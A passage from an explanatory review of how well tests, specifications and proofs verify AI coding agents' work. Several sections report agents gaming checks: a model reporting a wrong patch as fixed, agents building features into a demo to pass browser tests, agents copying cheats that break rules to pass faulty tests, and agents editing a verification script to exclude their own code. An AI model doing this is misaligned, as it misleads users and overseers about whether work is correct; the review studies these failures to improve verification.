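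The hold itself was important. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when ECLoop listed the missing evidence but blocked nothing. This is a clearer benefit than most of the gates in the previous section showed, perhaps because ECLoop requires facts the agent needs anyway and eventually stops blocking. ECLoop does not check whether the agent understood what it read. The bug reports in SWE-bench Verified are also fairly clear, and a vague report would give the model less information to build conditions from. Both models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may gain less.

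### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a mistake in the specification carries through to every later check, as with the customer list sorted by first name. In the cancellation example, customers can cancel until an order ships. Suppose the shop marks an order as shipped when the courier scans it, but staff seal the parcels the evening before. A customer who cancels at midnight gets a refund but still receives the parcel the next day. The code still meets the second criterion, the test passes and the traceability table has no gaps. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the danger grows when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, because a single misunderstanding can spread to all three.

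*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that errors in a specification reach every program generated from it, and concludes that people should review the specification instead of the generated code. A specification is often shorter than the code, and a warehouse manager who can't read Python could spot the problem with the parcels. Agarwal and colleagues likewise advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else. Most of their participants who wrote or approved the criteria didn't mention verification as a problem, though this doesn't show that they shipped fewer defects.

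The reply depends on people reading carefully, and many of the practitioners in these studies skim. Automated checks can help. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write a program and tests from each draft specification, then compared both with a program and tests known to be right. It traced each failure to the agent or the specification, and repeated the process until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures. A team building a new feature has no correct program to compare with, but it could have two agents build from the same draft and look for differences, which might expose an ambiguous rule. But the shipping rule is unambiguous, so both agents would probably build the same mistake.

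It is still unclear how much harm wrong specifications do. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that a model's code passed verification 12.4 percentage points less often when the model worked from its own formal specification than when it worked from a carefully prepared one. Part of that gap may exist because the prepared specification gave the model more information or different things to prove. Agarwal and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, which would count the defects missed by tests based on three kinds of criteria: those written by people, those written by agents and reviewed by people, and those nobody reviewed.

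## What does a passing test show?

A passing test shows that one version of the program gave the expected result on the tested inputs. It is evidence that a bug is gone only if the test would have failed with the bug present. In one study of a coding agent, 46% of the passing checks would also have passed on the buggy code. Tests from a project's own developers also miss many faults, and stricter tests reject about a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified.

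### A test that passes for the wrong reason

Django developers can write commands that print messages as they run. Printed text often waits in memory until the program flushes it, so a developer who wants users to see "Working..." right away calls `flush()`. But Django passes the output through a wrapper object, and calling `flush()` on that wrapper used to do nothing. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) had two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, each try to fix this bug twice.

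Django's own test for the fix replaces the underlying output stream's flush function with a mock, a stand-in object that records the calls it receives. Devstral repaired the wrapper's `flush()`, as Django's developers had done. Qwen left `flush()` as it was and changed `write()` so that every write also flushes the stream.

| Step in the test | Correct fix | Qwen's patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write "Working..." | No flush | The mock records a flush |
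| Call `flush()` | The mock records a flush | Nothing happens |
| Write "OK" | No flush | The mock records a flush |
| Assert that the mock recorded a flush | Passes | Passes |

The assertion checks that a flush happened at some point, but not which line caused it. Gao's follow-up test writes some text, clears the mock's record, calls `flush()`, and then checks for a recorded call. The correct fixes pass this test, but Qwen's patch fails it.

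Qwen's patch makes text appear as soon as the program writes it, so it might seem fine in everyday use. But it also crashes on output objects that can write but have no flush function, which the original code handles correctly. Neither fault showed up in the official tests that Gao ran, and Qwen reported the bug as fixed in both runs.

The test is also loose in another way. With the correct fix in place, Gao removed the call to `flush()` from the test, and the test still passed, probably because Python flushes an output object when discarding it. In a version of the test that kept the object alive, no flush was recorded and the assertion failed.

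This example covers only one bug and one wrong patch. In two of Gao's other cases, existing tests from the same project caught a faulty patch that had passed the selected checks. Running more of the existing tests is therefore a sensible first step, though it would not have helped with the flush patch.

### Would the test have failed on the buggy code?

One way to find out whether a test is relevant to a bug is to run it on the code that still has the bug. Xu and Wu (2026) did this in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* for 3,730 checks that an agent using gpt-5.6-sol ran while working on 110 real bugs.

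Each time the agent ran a check, the system saved the state of the code and separated the agent's test files from its changes to the program. It then reran the check on the buggy code, the agent's candidate patch and the developers' known fix. Without this separation, the check would bring part of the agent's patch into the buggy code.

Suppose a program formats dates wrongly for some countries, and the agent tests only that the output is a string. The test passes on the patched code, but it would also have passed before the patch. The table covers the 2,548 checks that passed on the candidate and gave usable results on the other two versions.

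| Buggy code | Known fix | What the pass shows | Number of checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Passes | The check detects the bug and accepts the developers' solution | 1,007 (39.5%) |
| Fails | Fails | The check separates the patch from the buggy code, but would reject the developers' solution | 370 (14.5%) |
| Passes | Passes | The patch has not broken this behaviour, but the bug may remain | 1,141 (44.8%) |
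| Passes | Fails | The result conflicts with the developers' solution | 30 (1.2%) |

The 1,141 checks that pass on all three versions can still catch regressions, but they are not enough on their own. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch based only on passing checks that could not have detected the bug.

In this scheme, the best kind of check fails on the buggy code and passes on the known fix, but a wrong patch can still pass it. Django's flush test fits this pattern, and both Qwen's patch and Devstral's pass it. Gao points out that no rule using only the results on the buggy code, the known fix and the patch being tested can tell the two patches apart.

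Xu and Wu then tested whether agents do better when they learn how their checks perform on the buggy code. After a passing check, one group of runs received the check's result on the buggy code. Another received a general reminder that a passing check may cover only part of the issue, and a third received no message.

| Share of runs | No message | General reminder | Result on the buggy code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
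| Ended with passing checks, none able to detect the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Included a check that failed on the buggy code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Solved the task | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, the replay result reduced the share of runs that ended on inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). Xu and Wu had decided in advance that 10 points was the smallest effect that would matter in practice, so the gain may or may not be large enough. The share of tasks solved barely changed, so agents seem to have gathered better evidence for patches of about the same quality.

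The benefit also depended on the setting. In a smaller trial on 20 tasks with another model, gpt-5.6-terra, the reminder alone reduced inadequate endings by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result produced no detectable further improvement. With gpt-5.6-sol in a workflow that required a plan and a verification phase, only 8.3% of runs ended inadequately to begin with, which left little to improve.

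The replay takes a median of only 11 seconds per run. It also doesn't require the known fix, which a team working on a new bug won't have. CI could run each new bug test on the old code and flag any that pass.

### How often are passing patches wrong?

The hidden tests that decide a SWE-bench score come from the project's developers, so they should be stricter than an agent's own checks. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many incorrect patches pass these tests. The team collected 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 then wrote more tests, some for code that the developers' fix affects and others to reject plausible but deliberately broken versions of that fix.

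The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). The top agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one of the tasks, Django passes a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches do not. All 25 pass the original test because its password, "secret", is already text, but they fail when the password is stored as a number.

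Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. The rest had smaller faults, such as mixing up data types or mishandling a boundary value.

The 19.8% depends on the new tests being fair, and GPT-5 wrote them with access to the developers' fixes. The team inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required details specific to the developers' fix. It corrected those tests before counting. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that 53 is a count of tasks, so it doesn't show how many correct patches the new tests would reject.

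A review of 33 studies covers an audit of 877 passing patches from three agents. Running all of the developers' existing tests, instead of only the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%). Comparing each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' version flagged 260 as suspicious. People inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

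Probably at least about 8% of passing patches from 2025 coding agents were wrong, and the share may have been closer to 20%. Much of the uncertainty comes from cases where nobody wrote down what the program should do.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Stricter tests can also reject correct code. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both how often tests accept wrong patches and how often they reject correct ones. Their benchmark has 619 tasks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. Coding agents write tests for each task's issue, and the benchmark runs those tests on the buggy code, the known fix and every patch.

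| Model writing the tests | Fail on the buggy code and pass on the known fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every result right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is very strict. A set of tests with a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, with independent errors, would judge all 134 correctly only about 26% of the time. The top three models are also too close in that column to rank.

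The acceptance figures are more useful for deciding whether to trust a result. Suppose half of the patches are correct. GPT-5.6-sol's tests pass 50% of the correct ones and at most 11% of the wrong ones, so a patch that passes is correct about 81% of the time. But a patch that fails is still correct about a third of the time, so an agent that treats every failure as a bug will often rewrite working code.

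In one example, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the known fix. However, the test did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and it required an error when the setting was empty. The bug report mentions neither point. For this task, the agent's tests accepted only 49.1% of the correct patches and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones.

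Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests, which have faults. They removed tasks whose official tests looked poor, but some labels are probably still wrong. They also removed the easiest tasks, so agents may write better tests for ordinary bugs than they did in this study.

### When the agent tests its own code

The agents in that benchmark wrote tests for other agents' patches. In daily work an agent usually tests code it has just written.

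*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compares tests that models write after faulty code with tests they write independently of it. Five models wrote solutions to short Python problems, and the researchers kept faulty solutions that failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests. The models' own tests detected about 14% of the faults when written after the code and 25% when written independently. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to detect.

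Writing tests first helps, but it doesn't eliminate errors in interpreting the task. In *FeatureArc*, when agents ended a stage with their own tests passing, the code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour only 52.7% of the time. If the previous stage had failed, that fell to 24.5%. In 239 stages with no failure in the stage before, the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests passed and covered every acceptance criterion. Over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. These results are much worse than in BOBA-Bench, where 8.3% of submissions failed after a passing run, presumably because FeatureArc's tasks are harder.

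Repeatedly revising code until it passes an agent's tests can also produce code that passes those tests but is still wrong. Wu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o revise patches using tests that a model had written. For each model, revision increased the number of patches that passed the generated tests by 22. The number that also passed the withheld tests rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o, while the number that failed them despite passing the generated tests rose by 14 and 13. Both models are old, but any agent that repeatedly revises its code against a flawed test can fit the code to that test in the same way.

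An agent's tests can miss the same things its code does, and real use can expose these gaps. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that wrote their own version of make, a tool that builds software, from its specification. All the agents' tests passed, but at first their version could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software revealed several missing features, which took about another week to add.

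Mocks can make the problem worse. A test that replaces the database with a mock may pass even if the code can't connect to the real one. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) finds that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks. Tests with mocks can still be correct, but fewer tests may exercise the connections between parts of a program.

### When the agent can run the deciding tests

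An agent can also work differently when it has access to the tests used to evaluate its work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, moving it from React to Angular, two frameworks for web interfaces. The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5.

The team judged the result with 222 browser tests. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. The agents never saw the tests' code, but in some runs they could run the tests and see each one's name and result.

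The team also checked where the code was for four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. Each model had three runs in each condition.

| Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a feature built into the demo instead of the library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access to the tests | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning that the tests are an aid and not the goal | 161 to 222 | 2 of 6 |
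| Access, without that warning and with less guidance | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

Agents built real but incomplete libraries when they didn't have the tests. With the tests, they scored nearly perfectly, but in seven of 12 runs at least one feature was missing from the library or the demo didn't use the library's version. The run that scored 161 was an exception. Its agent never ran the tests and, like the agents without them, built a real library.

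To confirm the result, the team disabled the library's code for resizing columns. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own copy of that code. The same change to a Claude run with an equally high score made 12 of the 29 tests fail. A developer who installed the GPT-5.5 library would get resizing code that none of the tests had run.

The agents didn't alter the tests or read their source, and the demos behaved as required. But the user had asked for a library, and the tests checked only the demo. A test that used the library in a new application, as another developer would, might have caught the problem. The study covered one task and 18 runs, so it can't show how common the problem is.

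In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri searched 504 steps of agent work for signs that agents had tampered with tests. Agents edited test files in 445 steps, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. The search flagged 45 steps for closer attention, with a total of 101 lines of assertions removed from existing tests. Removing an assertion can be legitimate when the required behaviour changes. The agent's version of the tests never passed while the original tests failed, and no agent marked a test to be skipped.

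Dhuri's projects were small and their tasks clear, so the agents had little reason to tamper with the tests. Dhuri's search also couldn't have found what Ma and colleagues found, because the agents in Ma's study didn't change the tests.

### When cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that had more reason to cheat. Each programming problem came with a faulty visible test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade working around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or stop and report the fault. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rule to pass the test.

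The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running gpt-5.6-luna. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. These figures are all for gpt-5.6-luna but come from different experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
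| A teammate's cheat is in the record, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit later reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The "accepted" label made agents much more likely to copy a cheat, but seeing an example of code that passed was often enough. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record already labelled it "accepted".

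How often agents cheated depended heavily on the model. One accepted cheat in the record led 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents and 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating had reached 30% of agents by the fourth round of one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents working on the next problem cheated.

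These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where correct code can usually pass the tests. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The contrast with Dhuri's results suggests that a faulty test is itself a risk, because an agent then has to choose between writing correct code and passing the test. Fixing a faulty visible test may therefore do more good than looking for agents that exploit it.

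Vaid recommends labelling work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests. This should keep a cheat that passes a faulty visible test from being accepted, though none of the experiments tried this rule. The rejected code would still be visible in the shared record, and Vaid leaves open whether deleting it would help.

### What hidden and protected tests repair

An agent can read a write-protected test but not change it. CI can enforce this by restoring the original test files before every run. The table compares this protection with hiding the test.

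| Problem | Write-protected test | Test hidden until the work is finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes or weakens the test | Solved | Solved |
| The code works only for the cases in the test | Still possible | Much less likely |
| The test checks too little | Still possible | Still possible |
| The test requires a detail that nobody stated | The agent can see it and comply | The agent has to guess |

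Even when a test's code is hidden, an agent that can keep running the test can use the results to guide its work. Ma and colleagues' agents saw only test names and results, and this changed what they built. Wu and colleagues argue that once a result has guided a revision, it no longer counts as unseen evidence. Yet Cuadron and Gupta found that telling agents their work had failed was useful. A team can keep both the feedback and the unseen evidence by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and holding back another for a final check. If the agent can try again after failing that check, the held-back tests also lose some of their value.

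Hidden tests can still be weak. Yu and colleagues re-examined patches from agents that couldn't see the SWE-bench Verified tests, and a fifth of the patches that had passed those tests failed the stronger ones. Qwen's patch would have passed the flush test whether or not the model could see the test.

Hiding a test also makes an unfair requirement harder to notice. OpenAI criticised one task for requiring the name `get_annotation` without stating it. An agent that could read the test would use that name, and a developer reading the failure could correct the specification. An agent that learns only that it failed may change code that was already right.

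For a new feature, a person or a separate agent can write the hidden tests from the acceptance criteria before any code exists. Someone should then compare the tests with the criteria, because the test writer and the coding agent may interpret an ambiguous criterion differently, and correct work would then fail the tests.

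## Which kinds of test give stronger evidence?

The strongest tests check a program's output against a reliable standard, on many inputs that nobody picked by hand. A differential test can do this if a trusted older or simpler version of the program exists, and a property test can do it if someone can state a rule that every output must obey. Hand-picked examples cover less, although a very large collection of them caught most of the mistakes in an AI-written port of half a million lines of code. Telling an agent to use a better method is not enough, and in one experiment doing so mostly made the software worse.

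### A bug that an example test misses

Suppose a calendar needs a function that merges overlapping intervals, so that meetings from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 5 become one busy period from 1 to 5. An agent writes this:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
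    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by start time. If one begins before the previous one has ended, the function joins them and keeps the later interval's end. It should keep the larger end, `max(merged[-1][1], end)`.

An example test gives the function [1,3] and [2,5] and expects [1,5]. It passes because the second meeting also ends last. But given a meeting from 1 to 4 and another from 2 to 3, the function returns a busy period from 1 to 3, so someone can double-book the hour from 3 to 4. The oracle is a single answer that the test's author worked out. The test runs in a fraction of a millisecond and covers only the input [1,3] and [2,5].

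### Property tests

A property test replaces the single answer with a rule for all answers. One rule for this function is that every point in an input interval must still be covered by the output. The test works like this:

1. The developer writes the rule in code and describes the valid inputs, such as lists of up to ten intervals.
2. A library, such as Hypothesis for Python, generates hundreds or thousands of lists and runs the function on each.
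3. The test checks the rule on every result.
4. After a failure, the library searches for a smaller input that also fails, and reports that one.

Here it might report [1,4] and [2,3]. The function returns [1,3], so the point 4 is no longer covered.

With two intervals, the bug appears whenever the one that starts later ends first, which means it is nested inside the other. If a generator picks four different endpoints at random, the intervals are equally likely to be separate, partly overlapping or nested. A random pair therefore misses the bug two times in three, but the chance that 20 pairs all miss it is (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%. Random inputs are much less likely to find a fault that depends on a rare value. If a function fails only for an interval that starts at exactly 40,000, and the generator picks starts evenly from a million values, 10,000 intervals have about a 1% chance of including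 one that starts there.

The rule is the test's oracle, and a rule that is too weak can let wrong code pass. A function that returned one long interval from the first start to the last end would keep every input point covered, but it would also fill any gaps between the intervals. A second rule, that the output covers nothing the input did not, would catch this. A function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy both rules, so the test also needs a rule that no two output intervals touch or overlap. Even with all three rules, a test that checked only whole numbers would accept [1,4] as a merger of [1,2] and [3,4], because no whole number lies between 2 and 3.

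*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) lists kinds of property that suit most projects. Decoding an encoded file should give back the original. An account balance should never become negative. Running the same migration twice should have the same effect as running it once. Tests of these properties are easy to write, but the first can pass even when the encoder and decoder share a mistake. If both use the wrong byte order, every file decodes correctly, but no other program can read the encoded files.

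The total running time is the time for one run multiplied by the number of inputs. A thousand inputs take almost no time on the interval function, but about 50 seconds if each needs 50 milliseconds of database work.

### Differential tests

A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. For the calendar, the second version could be deliberately slow and simple. It would look for any two intervals that touch or overlap, replace them with one that runs from the smaller start to the larger end, and repeat until none are left. This takes far too long on a big calendar, but a person can check the code by reading it. Given [1,4] and [2,3], the simple version returns [1,4], which differs from the first version's result and exposes the bug.

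The slow version is the oracle and supplies the complete answer, so the developer doesn't have to think of all three rules. The main drawback is having to build or preserve a second version and run both, but this takes little effort here because the lists are short.

Many functions also change something, such as a database. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026) recommends giving each version its own copy of the same starting state, then comparing the final states, errors, file writes and network requests as well as the returned values. Differences that don't matter, such as timestamps, must be removed first, but removing too much can hide a regression. Osmani suggests keeping a list of approved differences for places where the new system should behave differently.

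The method can't find a mistake that both versions make. If one agent writes both and assumes the last interval to start is also the last to end, both return [1,3] and the test passes. Using an old production system as the oracle avoids that problem, but then the old system's bugs count as correct behavior.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing evaluates the tests instead of the program. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests still pass on a mutant, they can't distinguish it from the original.

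The table covers four changes to the correct interval function, the one with `max`. The random inputs are assumed to include some unsorted lists and some intervals that touch without overlapping.

| Change | Example test | Rule that every point stays covered | Comparison with the slow version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the later interval's end | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Keep the earlier interval's end | Fails | Fails | Fails |
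| Leave out the sorting | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Leave touching intervals separate | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The example test detects one change in four. The first row is the agent's original bug, so a developer who saw that result would know to add a case with nested intervals.

Mutation testing can reveal a weak test even when the original program is wrong. Changing the agent's incorrect `end` to the correct `max(...)` exposes the weakness, because the example test passes with both versions. Someone still has to decide which version is right, since mutation testing has no standard of correctness other than the tests it is measuring.

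Some mutants behave exactly like the original. The correct function gives the same answer whether it sorts by start and end or by start alone, so no test can detect that change, and trying to catch 100% of mutants would waste time. Mutation testing also can't detect missing code. If the function should reject an interval that ends before it starts, but nobody wrote that check, there is no line to change. The method is also slow. Running a two-minute test suite on a thousand mutants takes about 33 hours on one machine, though tools can reduce this by running only the tests that reach the changed line.

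### End-to-end tests

An end-to-end test operates the whole running application as a user would, for example by putting an item in a basket, paying and reaching the confirmation page. The oracle is what should appear at each step. Osmani would choose this type if a team could have only one, because a unit test of one small part can pass while the feature is broken. A failed end-to-end test can supply a screenshot of the step that went wrong, which gives an agent more information than "timeout after 30 seconds".

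In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, browser tests passed on demo applications whose library lacked the tested features, which contradicts Osmani's further claim that end-to-end tests are difficult to fool. These tests can also miss bugs. A test of the calendar would find the interval bug only if its author thought to book one meeting inside another and then try the hour that should be taken. End-to-end tests are also slower than unit tests and fail at random more often.

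### Tests that fail at random

A test can be flaky because, for example, it waits a fixed time for a page that sometimes loads slowly. Even if each test in a suite of 200 fails by chance only once in 200 runs, about 63% of the suite's runs contain at least one false alarm.

Osmani warns that flaky tests train agents to rerun tests instead of fixing the code, and makes the same point in an earlier essay, *Agentic Verification* (2026). Neither piece gives data on how often this happens, but rerunning a test until it passes can hide a fault that appears only on some runs.

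Running the failing test repeatedly on the previous version of the code is more informative. If it fails there about as often, the new change probably didn't cause the failure. Developers can also remove some causes of randomness by setting the clock and the random seed (the number that determines a generator's sequence) to fixed values. For a property test, which is random by design, they can save the seed and turn each failing input into a permanent example test.

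Tests can also disturb one another. Some tests for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, use up every available network connection or start about 10,000 processes. When agents ran them in parallel, Sumner had to limit each run's memory and processor use, and the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

### How good are the tests that agents write?

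In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 tasks that each asked for tests of a particular behaviour in a real project. The agent's tests had to pass on the working code and fail after the grader replaced the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. They also had to cover every required scenario on a checklist written by software engineers and graded by a language model, and the agent had to submit an accurate list of its tests.

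GPT-5.4 in Codex scored highest, at 44.4%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored lowest, at 18.6%. Agents had to pass all three checks to succeed, so these scores don't mean that more than half of the tests passed on broken code. Pass rates were roughly 10 to 15 percentage points higher on the stub check than on the checklist, so missing scenarios were the more common problem.

In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that applies rules to incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document archive. The test used messages the function had already processed, and asserted that the function returned 0 and made no calls, and that two messages remained in the mailbox. These assertions also hold for the task's stub, which does nothing except return 0. The reference tests used cases where the function has a visible effect, such as a rule that deletes two of three messages.

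Raghavendra and colleagues found the same pattern in other failures. Agents wrote many tests with weak assertions and rarely checked what a function should leave unchanged. The stub is also much easier to catch than a typical mutant. The calendar's example test would meet that part of the grading because it fails on a stub, even though it misses the actual bug. Newer agents may write better tests. On 30 of the tasks, each new version of Claude Opus released between August 2025 and April 2026 did better than the one before.

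### Does it help to ask for a particular method?

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked agents to write a Rust program for Zstd, a compression format, from its published specification. Luu compared 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice about testing, while others added a short instruction such as "Use property-based testing" or asked for differential or mutation testing. Luu then used hidden tests to evaluate the finished programs.

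Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to use a specific method mostly made its programs worse. When the prompt gave no advice, the agent wrote many worthless unit tests, but its programs were still among the best. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs, usually to look for crashes. When told to use it, the agent generated random data that kept exercising the same parts of the code.

Luu reports in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* that the newer GPT-6 Astra used the methods more competently. Its fuzzing was structured and found real bugs. But at medium effort, Astra passed all the hidden tests in more than 99% of runs, at about $1 each, so the methods could hardly improve the result. Sol at medium effort had passed them all in about 63% of runs, at $3.50 each. On a harder task, the email protocol IMAP, Luu ran Astra 80 times per prompt. Some methods did somewhat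 better than no advice but cost more.

These experiments measured whether the finished program was right, not how much the test results would help someone decide whether to trust it. A good property test can help with that decision even if writing it didn't improve the code. Sol's results suggest that a team can't assume a property is good, and should read it or try it on a few mutants.

### What the Claude Code team recommends

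Osmani's November article describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is tested. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the product's code. Osmani recommends three kinds of test. End-to-end tests check for the result a user should see, property tests check that the code follows a stated rule, and differential tests compare the new system's output with the old system's during a migration. The inputs for differential tests can come from a generator or from a sample of real traffic.

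The article appears on an Anthropic site and promotes a way of using Anthropic's product. It does not report how many defects each kind of test caught. The only measured gain it reports, up to 10 points in task success, came from an internal trial in which a separate grader checked generated files against written criteria. This method is closer to review than to any of the three tests.

### A million assertions and 19 regressions

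Sumner's port of Bun is a better test of what a large suite can catch. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which developers manage memory by hand. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors, without changing its behaviour. In May 2026, one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they completed the port in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

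The oracle was Bun's existing test suite. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions. The first CI run had failures in 972 test files, and two days later 23 files still had failures. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on every platform, with none deleted or skipped. Before merging, he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

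By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. One came from this kind of line:

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

In Zig, the equivalent line always calls the function inside the brackets, but in Rust, the compiler removes the whole line from the version users receive. Automatic page reloading therefore worked in the developers' debug build but failed for some users. A test run on the debug build could not have found this bug, however many assertions it made.

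Another regression crashed Bun when it read UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes. A property test that fed the function random bytes might have missed it too, because the text must begin with a particular two-byte marker, which random data has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing. A developer would have to tell the generator to include it. A third regression lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

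The team has since added fuzzing for all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. About 100 billion runs have led to around 15 fixes. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, which had passed the same test suite.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a Claude model that was not yet public. The article discloses this, and its detailed list of mistakes makes it more useful than most company accounts. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in an installed copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release, which supports Sumner's claim that the port was already in use but does not show whether the port is correct.

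### Matching a game byte for byte

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes agents that reconstructed the source code of an old first-person shooter from the compiled game. Three agents wrote C++ and a fourth reviewed it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game. The reconstructed version started, showed its menu and loaded maps, which Heumann's team took as a sign that the code was good.

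The code was readable but wrong. Agents had invented some logic and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. Nobody had defined what counted as correct, and the project aimed to modernise the game, so the reviewer could not tell an error from an intended change. It often accepted whatever justification the author had left in a comment.

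The team then put modernisation aside and added an automatic check. According to CodeReport Global, which summarises Heumann's account, the check compiled each reconstructed function with the tools that had built the original game, then compared the bytes with the original's. Where the bytes contained a memory address, it checked that both versions referred to the same thing. Agents tried to get around this by pasting in low-level machine instructions instead of writing C++, and by editing the check to exclude their functions. The team moved the check into CI and compared the script's hash with a stored value.

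According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, 99% of the game's functions are now present and 83% match the original. If a function's bytes and addresses match the original's, it does the same thing on every input, which testing a sample of inputs can't establish. The functions that don't match may be wrong, or they may do the same thing with different instructions, since a harmless change in the source can alter the compiler's output.

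Few projects can use an oracle this strict. It requires the original program and the tools that built it, and it works only for code that should not change. It would reject any bug fix, and it can't check a new feature because the original has no equivalent to compare it with.

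## What does a mathematical proof of a program establish?

A mathematical proof establishes that a program meets a formal specification on every input the specification allows. It doesn't establish that the specification describes what anyone wanted, or that the program is compiled and run correctly. AI systems can now prove nearly every task in several benchmarks of short programs, but the best result on whole repositories is 27 of 43. Specifications are a weaker point, as an audit of one benchmark found that half of its hand-written specifications were arguably wrong.

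### From type checking to full proof

Several kinds of tool reason about code without relying on test runs. They differ in how much they can guarantee.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type checking | No operation receives the wrong kind of value, such as text where it needs a number | Whether the value is correct |
| Static analysis | The code is free of one kind of fault, such as reading past the end of a list, provided the tool never misses that fault | All other faults |
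| Model checking | A rule holds in every state that a simplified model of the system can reach | Whether the code behaves like the model |
| Full proof | The code meets its specification on every permitted input | Whether the specification is right |

A type checker would accept the faulty calendar function from the previous section, because the wrong end time is still a number. Static analysis can find faults that type checking misses, but the limit that Turing and Rice proved means that an analyser that always answers yes or no must miss some faults or raise some false alarms.

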